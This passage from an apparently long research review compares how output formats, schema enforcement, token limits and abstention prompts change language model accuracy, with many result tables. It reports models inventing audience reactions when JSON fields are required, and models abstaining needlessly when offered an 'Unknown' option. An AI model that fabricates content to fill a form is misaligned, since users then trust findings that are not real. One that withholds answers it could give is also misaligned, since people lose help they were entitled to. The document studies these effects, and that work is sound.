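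2. A related test for more than two variants, Cochran's Q, checked whether the role affected accuracy.
3. If both the format and the role had an effect, a third test checked whether the two were linked once correctness was taken into account.

The researchers used the outcome to place each pairing in one of five causal structures, such as "only the format matters" or "neither matters". These labels add little on whether format matters. The first step already tests that, because the researchers set the format themselves and kept the rest of the prompt fixed.

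The table shows GPT-4o's average score in percent over the five roles. An asterisk marks a difference from freeform with a *p* below 0.05.

| Task | Freeform | JSON | XML | YAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 95.1 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Last Letter | 94.0 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 97.7* |
| Last letters rearranged into a word | 88.6 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| Shuffled Objects | 99.2 | 96.5* | 97.4 | 98.9 |
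| Checking facts in credit decisions | 69.3 | 70.0 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Checking causes in credit decisions | 48.4 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
| IT operations | 25.0 | 33.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Whether code compiles | 83.1 | 82.6 | 81.8 | 79.1 |

The main result is that format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. These scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight question sets times three formats), each counted twice, at significance thresholds of 5% and 10%. At 5%, two comparisons showed an effect, and one of those was a gain. At 10%, there was also a third effect, a four-point loss with YAML on the code task. If format made no difference, 24 tests would still produce about one false positive at 5% and two or three at 10%, so the GPT-4o results are close to what chance would give.

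The JSON effect on Shuffled Objects is also fragile. Its *p*-value ranged from 0.007 to 0.063, depending on how strongly the researchers assumed the five tests overlap. When they obtained JSON through function calling, in which the model fills in the fields of a predefined function, the loss shrank from 2.7 points to 1.4 and was no longer significant.

The number of questions determines how small an effect this null result can rule out. If 10% of questions are answered correctly in only one of two equally accurate formats, the sample-size formula given earlier for McNemar's test implies that a single comparison could show the formats to be within about 12 points of each other with 40 questions (the IT set), 6 points with 200 (the math, object and code sets) and 2 points with 1,782 (each of the two credit sets). An eight-point rise on the IT set was not significant, and an eight-point fall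 could easily have been missed too.

Some of the tasks also left little room for an effect. GPT-4o scored 99% on Shuffled Objects in freeform, so the task was easy enough that the extra work of formatting was unlikely to cause mistakes. On the causal credit questions, which have yes-or-no answers, it scored 48%, close to chance, so its accuracy may have had little room to fall. The factual credit questions are the most informative because there are 1,782 of them and the score was middling. They showed no difference larger than 2 points.

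*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites the study as a sign that confounding may explain earlier format effects. This is plausible for capable models with well-matched prompts, but it doesn't follow for weaker models, because Yuan and colleagues found clear losses in some of them. The next table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent for four smaller models, with replies in the wrong format counted as wrong.

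| Model | Freeform | JSON | XML | YAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 96.2 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 94.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.5 | 84.7 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.9 | 71.1 | 78.7 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6 | 58.6 | 83.3 | 78.8 |

JSON lowered Llama's accuracy by 25 points, while XML barely lowered it. To separate format failures from wrong answers, the researchers repeated the analysis using only questions that the model had answered in the required format under every role. Llama's JSON loss was still 24 points, so its answers themselves were worse. Phi's loss shrank from 17 points to 3, so most of it came from replies in the wrong format. The remaining questions may be easier than average, so this second analysis could understate the loss.

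Structured formats also lowered the accuracy of at least one newer model. On Shuffled Objects, GPT-4.1 fell from 98.5% in freeform to 85.9% in JSON and 93.4% in YAML, and both losses were highly significant. Format made no significant difference on the other two tasks it was given. OpenAI's o3, which has built-in thinking, scored 100% on Shuffled Objects in all three formats.

### Information extraction is more sensitive to format

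The studies discussed so far test formats on tasks with a single answer. In information extraction, the model has to find and label several items in a text. *Slot filling* extracts the details of a request, and *named-entity recognition* finds names of people, places and organizations.

Researchers usually score these tasks with F1, which combines two measures:

- precision = correct items / items the model returned
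- recall = correct items / items it should have found
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, the request "Book a table for four at Luigi's in Leeds on Friday" contains four items: the party size, restaurant, city and day. If the model returns three items and two are right, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4. F1 is 0.57, or 57 on a 100-point scale.

*Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON, XML and plain key-value pairs for 13 open models on four slot-filling and language-understanding benchmarks and three named-entity benchmarks. Changing the format moved F1 by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and benchmark. The 46-point change is the largest among up to 91 combinations, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect. *Lost in Formatting* (Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, 2026) ran more than 280 experiments with models fine-tuned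 for extraction. Some F1 scores shifted by over 40% when only the format changed, and no format was best everywhere. Fine-tuned models normally learn their output format during training, so these shifts may reflect how well models learn each format as well as how they respond to a prompt.

A format can affect the score in more ways in extraction than in question answering. In a question-answering reply, a lenient parser can often find the letter B even if the tag around it is broken. In extraction, if a missing bracket makes the reply unreadable, the model can lose all four items in the restaurant request. The format also changes what the model has to write. With XML tags placed inside the sentence, it copies the whole request and marks each item where it occurs, as in `in <city>Leeds</city>`. With JSON, it lists the items separately and must decide exactly which words belong to each. A strict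 scorer may reject "in Leeds" when the target is "Leeds", and a schema with a single city field can't hold both cities in "a train from Leeds to York".

Lepagnol and colleagues therefore propose choosing the format separately for each model and dataset by trying the options on a small development sample. The chosen format, like the best of several prompts, then needs testing on new questions.

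## Where does the lost accuracy come from, and which models still lose it?

Some models still score lower in JSON or XML even when the reasoning comes before the answer and a lenient parser reads the reply. The loss could come from the prompt asking for the format, from software enforcing it, or from longer replies hitting the length limit. Several 2026 studies tried to separate these causes.

### Requesting a format and enforcing it

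*The Format Tax* measures the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of constrained decoding. The researchers collected a freeform reply to each question, then a reply to a prompt that requested a format and included a schema and two worked examples. They then ran the same prompt with constrained decoding. The drop in accuracy from the freeform reply to the requested format comes from the request. Any further drop comes from constrained decoding, because the prompt stays the same.

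The experiment covered six open models, with built-in thinking turned off, answering in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a typesetting language for documents with math. The benchmarks were MATH-500 (500 competition math problems), GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format, 39 showed a significant loss of accuracy by McNemar's test. In 36 of the 39, asking for the format was enough to produce a significant loss. Enforcing the format had a significant effect in 15, and was the sole cause in only three of those.

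These counts understate the effect of enforcement. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6, nearly 30% of the total loss. Enforcement also had a larger effect on math. The table shows freeform accuracy on MATH-500 and the change from it in points. Each change is an average over three prompts, which gave the model the schema, the examples or both.

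| Model | Freeform | JSON requested | JSON enforced | XML requested | XML enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 | −6.5 | −10.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 | −4.6 | −9.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 | −4.1 | −12.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | −6.3 | −9.8 | −5.7 | −13.6 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 | −6.0 | −13.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | −1.0 | −0.9 | −14.2 | −2.7 |
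| Mean | 81.6% | −6.6 | −11.0 | −6.9 | −10.3 |

Here the request accounts for about 60% of the JSON loss and two thirds of the XML loss. The split depends on the prompt. When the prompt included both the schema and the examples, enforcement raised the average JSON loss from 8.3 points to 10.7. When it included the examples but no schema, enforcement raised the loss from 4.8 points to about 12. The headline count of 36 out of 39 comes from the prompt with both, which already specified what the software would require.

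Unreadable answers can't explain much of the remaining loss in accuracy. A rule-based parser inflated the average MATH-500 loss to 10.1 points, so the researchers replaced it with a language model that compared each reply with the correct answer, and the loss fell to 6.6. On all three benchmarks, they also accepted correct answers in badly formatted replies. Enforcing the format raised the share of replies in valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but average accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for freeform replies.

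### Changed answers and changed length

In the same paper, 24.1% of the answers that were right in freeform became wrong when the prompt only requested the format, and 25.9% did when software enforced it. Unlike the flip rate used earlier, these rates don't count answers that went from wrong to right. Combined with the average accuracies, they imply that roughly 15 of every 100 questions went from right to wrong and 10 or 11 went the other way.

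Some of these changes are noise, because the models sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and answered each question once per prompt. Without a second freeform run to measure that noise, we can't use the 24.1% to estimate how many answers the format itself made wrong. The small difference between the two rates is more informative, because both include the same kind of noise.

Answers changed most often when the format changed the length of the reply. About 71% of the structured replies were shorter than their freeform counterparts, and the median difference was 162 tokens. The share of right answers that became wrong was lowest when the two replies were about equally long, and exceeded 40% when the structured reply was much shorter or much longer. All six models had this U-shaped pattern, with and without enforcement.

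The researchers infer that a format request compresses or redirects the visible reasoning and so changes the answer. The shorter replies fit this explanation, but the questions themselves could also produce the pattern. A model that is unsure how to solve a problem may write 200 tokens on one attempt and 2,000 on the next, and reach different answers, even when the format stays the same. Comparing length changes between two freeform runs would help separate these explanations.

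### Tests that disagree about enforcement

*Constrained Decoding*, published in October 2026, gives a mathematical argument for why enforcement need not hurt. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and has only the answer left to write. Blocking the forbidden tokens changes the probability of the right answer as follows:

enforced probability = original probability / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

Each *Z* is the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens at one step of the right answer. No *Z* can exceed 1, so if the format permits the right answer, enforcement can't lower its probability.

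In the train question, suppose the model gives the first token a 60% chance of being "B", 20% of being "C" and 20% of being "The". If the format allows only a letter, *Z* is 0.8 and the chance of "B" rises to 75%. But if every reply beginning with "The" would have gone on to name option B, a lenient parser would have marked 80% of the unconstrained replies correct. The argument excludes this case because it assumes that any answer outside the required format is marked wrong. The argument also applies only once the reasoning is fixed. Constrained decoding that starts at the first token affects the reasoning too, and the paper concludes that it can then either raise or lower accuracy.

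In the paper's experiments, enforcement made more replies readable but seems to have left the quality of the answers unchanged. It raised GSM8K accuracy in JSON from 42.1% to 71.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 56.7% to 90.9% for Qwen3 8B. Without enforcement, the parser could read only 58.7% of Llama's replies and 62.6% of Qwen's. It rejected valid JSON inside a Markdown code block, for example. Dividing accuracy without enforcement by the share of readable replies gives 71.7% and 90.6%, almost exactly the enforced scores.

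Some models still scored lower when they wrote their reasoning inside JSON. Qwen3 1.7B scored 63.4% that way and 75.8% when it reasoned in ordinary text and put only the answer in JSON. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were 71.8% and 77.8%. For Qwen3 8B, they differed by only half a point. These results support the view that the request for JSON causes most of the lost accuracy.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite. It tested three open models on 200 GSM8K questions with five random seeds and thinking off.

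| Model | Freeform | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting JSON raised two of the scores, while enforcing it lowered Llama's by 25.3 points. Yuan and colleagues had earlier found that the same model lost 25 points on the same benchmark when the prompt only asked for JSON. One possible explanation is that Llama often didn't follow the request in the newer test, so the full loss from reasoning in JSON appeared only when software enforced the format. If so, whether a loss appears at the request or at enforcement may depend on how reliably the model follows the format request under a particular prompt.

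Enforcing a format can also sharply reduce accuracy for one combination of model and format. In *The Format Tax*, GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points on MATH-500 when the prompt requested XML and 59.4 when the service enforced it. Under enforcement, its replies got shorter, and it filled the answer field with placeholders about how to proceed instead of calculating. It scored 29.5%, while its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and enforcement. Enforced JSON caused no such drop, so the researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model for JSON and that the skill did not carry over to XML.

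### Formatting after the reasoning

If writing the reasoning in a required format causes the loss, a model should regain accuracy when it reasons first and formats later. In two-step formatting, the model answers in ordinary text and a second call converts the answer to the required format. *The Format Tax* found that two-step formatting significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Built-in thinking raised accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11.

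The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models, using the prompt with both schema and examples and no enforcement.

| Model and benchmark | Freeform | JSON | Two-step JSON | Freeform, thinking on | JSON, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, MATH-500 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 86.6 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, ZebraLogic | 64.8 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B, MATH-500 | 90.5 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 89.7 | 90.8 |
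| OLMo 3 7B, ZebraLogic | 69.3 | 65.0 | 74.2 | 51.7 | 54.0 |

For Qwen3 32B, thinking removed the gap between JSON and freeform scores and raised both. For OLMo 3 7B on ZebraLogic, thinking also removed the gap, but it lowered both scores by more than ten points. The token limit was 8,192, so OLMo may often have run out of tokens before it answered. A second call after thinking raised its JSON score to 66.2%, perhaps because the extra call let the model finish. Eight of the 11 significant losses from thinking were on ZebraLogic. A closed gap is therefore poor evidence of a good setup unless the scores are also high.

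Two-step formatting usually matched or beat freeform, so the second call probably did more than copy the answer. It may have given the model another chance to commit to an answer or correct one. The second call can also make a correct answer wrong. When Qwen3 8B had to convert its ZebraLogic replies to LaTeX from a formal grammar, it scored 36.3 points below freeform without examples and slightly above freeform with them.

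Neither two-step formatting nor thinking fully eliminated the loss in open-ended writing. A language model judge scored Qwen3 32B's writing 6.8 points lower when the prompt required LaTeX, and removing the markup before judging didn't help. Two-step formatting cut the loss to 0.5 points. With thinking on, the loss was 8.4 points when the model wrote and formatted in a single call.

A second call roughly doubles the token count, whereas the trigger-token design in *Thinking Before Constraining* needs only one call and adds 10 to 20 tokens. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% with this design, against 74.7% with the two-step method in Tam and colleagues' study. On Last Letter, Llama scored 69.1% against 70.1%, and Gemma 2 9B scored 65.9% against 56.8%. Tam and colleagues' parser missed some answers on other tasks, so part of the improvement may come from better answer extraction.

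### A long schema on hard math

*Capacity, Not Format* proposes that formatting lowers accuracy only when a model has little ability to spare. It tested four commercial models on MATH-Hard, a sample of 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The 82-character baseline prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The 1,774-character JSON prompt required separate fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, a series of steps with checks, and the final answer.

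A longer, more demanding instruction could lower accuracy in any format, so the paper added a prose control, a 1,280-character prompt for the same content in ordinary text. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs except for GPT-4o in XML.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema | Long XML schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
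| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

Haiku lost 36.2 points when answering in JSON and 8.0 when answering in detailed prose, so the extra content requirements alone can't explain the other 28.2 points. GPT-4o mini lost 28.0 points in JSON and 8.6 in detailed prose, while Sonnet lost almost nothing.

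Sonnet's result is less secure than it looks. In a separate experiment, it scored 93% with the long schema but 60% and 63% in two later reruns, while its scores with shorter schemas stayed stable. The paper attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service. Whatever the cause, the drop weakens the claim that Sonnet has ability to spare, because that claim depends on its long-schema score.

### Truncation and competition

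Haiku's large loss has a simple explanation. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON replies hit the limit, and 45 of those 49 replies were wrong. None of its replies to the short prompt hit the limit. Raising the limit for the JSON prompt gave these results:

| Token limit | Replies that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

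The loss shrank from 36.2 points to 4.7. On 100 questions, a single run with five losses and no gains would give a *p* of 0.06 in McNemar's test, so a gap of this size could be chance. The JSON score of 84.0% is also higher than the 80.7% for detailed prose. For Haiku, these data provide no good evidence that JSON itself lowers accuracy once the model has room to finish.

Truncation can cause a loss this large even without a special format. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3 8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a 256-token limit and 92.0% with a 512-token limit, using the same prompt. In a first measurement of JSON's effect, the freeform baseline scored only 27.2% because thinking was on and the model ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so the author discarded the measurement.

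The token limit doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's loss. None of its replies hit the 2,048-token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 changed its JSON score only from 34% to 36%. *Capacity, Not Format* attributes the loss to formatting competing with reasoning, with keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields taking up some of the ability the model needs for the math.

GPT-4o mini does lose accuracy, but the data don't establish that writing valid JSON uses up the model's ability. With a light schema that had one reasoning field and a 117-character description, the model scored 58.3%, against 59.0% for the short prompt in the same experiment. With the long schema, it scored 36.3%. If writing JSON were the cause, the light schema should have noticeably lowered the score too. The long schema has more fields, more nesting and a longer description, and it divides the solution into prescribed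 parts. The model may do worse because it has to solve problems in an unhelpful order, for example by describing its approach before it has tried anything.

The paper's other evidence has similar limits:

- Accuracy on other benchmarks served as the measure of spare ability. Lower scores there did go with larger JSON losses, but Sonnet and Haiku had nearly equal scores on MATH-Hard and very different losses.
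- Sonnet solved the problems that both models got right in a median of 94 tokens, against 665 for Haiku. The paper reads this as a sign of spare ability, but it also explains directly why Haiku hit the limit more often.
- In a review of 35 problems that Haiku got right with the short prompt and wrong in JSON, 20 errors involved missing reasoning. With half of the replies cut short, many of those may simply have been unfinished.

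Delayed formatting, in which the model reasons freely and then writes JSON in the same reply, recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o scored 58.3% with delayed formatting and 53.0% with the short prompt. The method is useful for anyone who needs JSON, but the cause of the loss is still uncertain because the delayed prompt was also much shorter than the long-schema prompt.

The largest drop, from 60% with the short prompt to 10%, came when the service forced GPT-4o mini to reply with a function call. Its replies contained only the function's fields, so this result mostly measures how well the model answers hard math problems without writing out its working. When the model could choose whether to call the function, it did so on eight of the 100 problems and scored 57% overall.

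### Why Haiku lost nothing in one study and 36 points in the other

*The Format Tax* found no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MATH-500, where it scored 91.8% in freeform and 92.9% when the prompt requested JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* found the 36.2-point loss on MATH-Hard. The two sets of results are compatible, although *Capacity, Not Format* presents its own as a challenge to the idea that commercial models no longer lose accuracy to format instructions.

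| Problems | JSON schema | Token limit | Freeform | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Two fields | 8,192 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| MATH-Hard | One reasoning field | 2,048 | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| MATH-Hard | Long schema | 2,048 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| MATH-Hard | Long schema | 8,192 | 88.7% | 84.0% |

Problem difficulty explains little of the difference. MATH-Hard contains only the hardest problems, but Haiku's freeform scores on the two sets were only a few points apart. JSON with a light schema did not lower its score on the hard problems. Its score collapsed only when the long schema made replies longer and the low token limit cut them off. Hard problems contributed because they need longer solutions. On GSM8K, Haiku scored 96% with either the short prompt or the long schema.

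### How much do stronger models lose?

The other commercial models in *The Format Tax* showed no consistent pattern. When asked for JSON or XML, Haiku scored within about two points of its freeform results on all three benchmarks, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored between half a point below and 5.6 points above its own. The older GPT-5 nano lost 11.3 points on ZebraLogic in JSON, while GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5. The researchers checked a sample of the gains and found that the freeform replies mostly contained genuine reasoning errors. They suggest that the template helped the model work through the clues in order.

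These are mostly small or fast models, so their results are weak evidence about the largest ones. *Capacity, Not Format* tested Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 AIME problems. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% with free reasoning to 91.0% in JSON. In JSON, it lost ten problems it had solved with free reasoning and gained three it had missed (*p* = 0.092). On GPQA Diamond, it lost 17 and gained nine, a drop of 4.0 points (*p* = 0.169).

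Pooling the two benchmarks gives a *p* of 0.024, but the decision to pool them came after the results were known. On 500 math questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Opus lost 41 correct answers and gained 40, and including these questions raises the pooled *p* to 0.17. The paper excludes them as too hard to show a format effect, but Opus answered 28.8% correctly, so it had 144 right answers to lose. With extended thinking on, the AIME gap narrowed to 2.3 points. A small loss on difficult problems is plausible for Opus, but 133 problems aren't enough to establish one.

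The newest models in these studies gained from more explicit format instructions. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether models know when to act and when to ask a question or propose changing a requirement. In an apartment search, for example, the model should simply choose if one apartment is best whatever the missing preference turns out to be. The researchers gave GPT-6-Astra, Claude-5-Sonnet and Gemini-3.1-Pro the same 2,160 tasks under three output requirements:

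- the original prompt, which could already ask for structured output
- explicit JSON, with named fields, allowed values and a description of what each field must contain
- the same JSON plus evidence for the decision, such as the best action under each possible preference.

The table shows results in percent, in that order. The last column counts only replies with the right decision and acceptable content, such as a valid action or a question about the missing preference.

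| Model | Right decision | Right decision and content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 92.6 → 94.6 → 97.6 | 50.8 → 94.4 → 97.5 |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 85.7 → 90.6 → 94.2 | 32.2 → 87.1 → 91.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.1 → 95.8 → 97.0 | 50.8 → 95.8 → 97.0 |

The program could parse all of GPT-6-Astra's replies under every requirement, so invalid JSON can't explain the improvement. Much of the rise in the last column occurred because the original prompt often didn't specify the exact content that the checker tested for. The decisions themselves also improved. Describing each field specifies what a model should work out, and asking for evidence resembles a reasoning instruction. The study had no matched freeform condition, so it can't show whether JSON syntax lowers these models' accuracy.

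The gains were uneven. On tasks that asked whether a set of requirements could be met, explicit JSON lowered GPT-6-Astra's accuracy from 91.4% to 89.7%, although adding evidence then raised it to 93.3%. In an earlier experiment on 360 tasks, the open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 77.2% with the original prompt to 74.7% with JSON and 71.1% with evidence. Its replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, and 53 of the 360 JSON attempts produced no usable response. Raising the limit to 3,072 under the original prompt increased accuracy by 7.8 points, so truncation may have contributed to the losses.

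Token limits affect newer commercial models too. On the same 360 tasks, raising Claude-5-Sonnet's limit, which includes its thinking, from 2,048 to 3,072 tokens increased accuracy from 80.3% to 85.8%. The number of replies that hit the limit fell from 55 to 23.

Field order caused some of the largest losses in older models, but Claude-5-Sonnet was more accurate when it gave its decision before its analysis. Li and colleagues found that it made the right decision on 90.6% of the tasks in that order, compared with 86.9% when the analysis came first. Putting the decision first corrected 19 decisions and made six correct ones wrong (McNemar's test, *p* ≈ 0.015). A model that has already thought through a problem may gain little from a second analysis in the reply.

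## How do format and instructions change how often a model abstains?

Whether "I don't know" is a good reply depends on the question. If the train question gave only the departure time, nobody could work out the length of the journey, and a model would be right to decline. This is a *warranted abstention*. The same reply to the full question is a *needless abstention*, because the two times determine the answer. A prompt can increase both kinds at once, so measuring its effect takes two rates:

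- warranted abstention rate = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions
- needless abstention rate = abstentions on answerable questions / all answerable questions

A model that always abstains scores 100% on both.

When a model can't find the answer to a question, abstaining may be better than guessing. Researchers therefore sometimes call an abstention needless only if the model has answered the same question correctly under another prompt.

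Unparsed replies should be counted separately from both answers and abstentions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tests a prompting method that allows abstention and records its unreadable replies separately from its explicit abstentions. The two comparison prompts require an answer, so the study counts their malformed replies as wrong.

### Required fields and invented answers

A structured reply can leave a model no way to abstain. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models 40 social-media posts with counts of likes and replies but without the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting. Any description of the reaction had to be invented. The post and the question stayed the same under three output requirements:

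- **Free text:** two to four sentences.
- **JSON with a way out:** every field accepts either "insufficient_evidence" or null, which marks an empty value.
- **JSON with required fields:** the model must choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction. No permitted value means "no evidence".

A program scored the JSON replies, and a language model judged the free-text ones. The table shows the percentage of replies with an invented reaction.

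| Model | Free text | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

Only GPT-5.5 jumped from 2% to 100%, inventing a reaction in one of 40 free-text replies and in all 40 replies with required fields. In the required fields it reported, for example, that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes. It ran at high reasoning effort, so built-in thinking did not prevent this.

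When the fields are required, a model can avoid inventing a sentiment only by breaking the schema, so GPT-5.5's 100% invention rate mainly shows that it always followed the schema. The nine open models already invented a reaction in 91% of their free-text replies on average, so required fields could raise that average by at most nine percentage points.

Haiku scored 0% by answering all 40 required-field prompts with prose explaining why it could not fill in the form. A person would call these replies warranted abstentions, but a program that expects JSON could not parse them. Opus gave the same kind of explanation in 39 of 53 replies and invented a reaction in seven.

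Usman repeated the test with 20 customer-support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented nothing in free text or in JSON that allowed it to abstain, but it invented something in all 20 replies with required fields. It chose a customer sentiment from the fixed list in all 20, invented complaints in three and never invented a quotation. The type of field helps explain the difference, because the model could write "no quote available" in the quotation field, but the sentiment list had no such option.

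The three Claude models invented nothing about the tickets under any requirement. With required fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time, while Opus returned JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the tickets did include a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals did not come from general caution. The subject also mattered a lot for Sonnet, which invented a reaction to 90% of the posts under the same kind of schema.

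Instructions not to guess often failed to stop models from inventing reactions when the format had required fields. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. With required fields, this changed nothing for four of them, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4 went from inventing a reaction every time to returning only nulls, and Opus continued to resist inventing one. Each model had only ten trials. In an earlier version of the task with free-text answers, the instruction cut invented reactions from 39% to 4%, but the different task versions mean the two results are not directly comparable.

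The commercial models ran through their developers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these instructions would weaken the effect. They could also strengthen it, since instructions written for programming tools may make a model more likely to follow a schema exactly.

### When a field may be empty

Allowing an empty value stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing reactions but helped few of the other models. Usman writes that all nine open models ignored the option, which is a slight overstatement. Gemma 4 26B invented a reaction in 60% of its replies when it could leave the value empty, compared with 88% in free text. The other eight invented one in at least 92% of replies when given the option.

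Usman also enforced the schema with constrained decoding on five open models, which made a refusal in prose impossible. The schema permitted "insufficient_evidence" and null, but every reply still contained an invented reaction. In 200 trials, the models never used these values for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, though they used them 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. Usman concludes that the models avoid abstaining where it would leave them without an answer. But these five models had invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their free-text replies, so we can't tell from this test how enforcement affects a model that abstains well in prose.

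Benchmarks also disagree about what a model should write when a value is missing from the source. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from documents, distinguishes between a field with a value, a field marked null and a field left out of the reply. It counts an omission when the reply leaves out a field that has a value in the answer key, and a hallucination when the reply supplies a value for a field that the key marks null.

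*SO-Bench* (2025), which tests extraction from images, prompts models with nearly the opposite rule. When a model can't read a required field, it should use the schema's default value or, if there is none, the first value in the permitted list. For text, it should write one or more "#" characters, and it may use null only where the schema allows it. A model that follows this prompt might enter "positive" because that value comes first in the list. PhantomFill would count the same entry as invented, and someone using the data later could not tell it from a real finding.

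### Do answer tags affect abstention?

Few studies test this question directly. No published study appears to have run a clean test, which would give a model answerable and unanswerable questions with and without an answer tag, and the same permission to abstain each time.

A prompt can require a marked final answer and still let the model abstain. A prompt in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) requires the final answer inside a LaTeX box and includes a box containing "I don't know" among its examples. A model can't abstain in a tag that accepts only the letters A to D, so the permitted answers probably matter more than the markup around them.

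The closest evidence comes from a study that kept the format fixed and changed the instructions. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) gave three small open models factual questions, each with five passages of text. Constrained decoding forced every reply into JSON whose first field had to be either "answer" or "abstain", so unparsed replies can't explain any difference between the instructions.

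One prompt did not mention abstention, another told the model to abstain if the passages lacked the necessary information, and a third also told it to reason about this first. When none of the passages contained the answer, the models answered fewer than 4% of questions in five of the six combinations of model and question set, even without an instruction to abstain. In the sixth, Phi-4-mini answered 26.7%. With the instruction, the models answered 1% or less in all six.

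The models did much worse when one passage had been altered to support a wrong answer. The table gives averages over the six combinations, in percent.

| Instruction | Answered despite the false passage | Needless abstention with two weak passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 2.2 |
| Abstain if information is missing | 41.6 | 8.7 |
| Reason about this, then decide | 37.8 | 11.5 |

The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly when all five passages were good. The instruction to abstain had a drawback as well as a benefit. With five good passages, it led the models to withhold 378 answers they had otherwise given, 45.8% of which were correct.

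The small effect of the reasoning instruction says little about reasoning, because the schema puts the decision field before the reasoning field.

Both this study and PhantomFill tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In PhantomFill, the models invented a reaction every time, even though each field allowed a special value for abstaining. Here, they nearly always abstained when the passages lacked the answer. The difference may arise because a separate choice between "answer" and "abstain" works better than a special value in each field. This is a guess, because the tasks also differed and Setiawan told the models to use only the passages provided.

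### An "Unknown" option that cost 20 points

Giving a model the option to abstain can also make it abstain needlessly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added "Unknown" to the permitted answers for 500 true-or-false questions from each of two logic benchmarks. All the questions had a definite answer. FLD contains artificial chains of deduction, and FOLIO contains premises in everyday language. The prompts with and without "Unknown" both asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives results in percent.

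| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Abstention with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |

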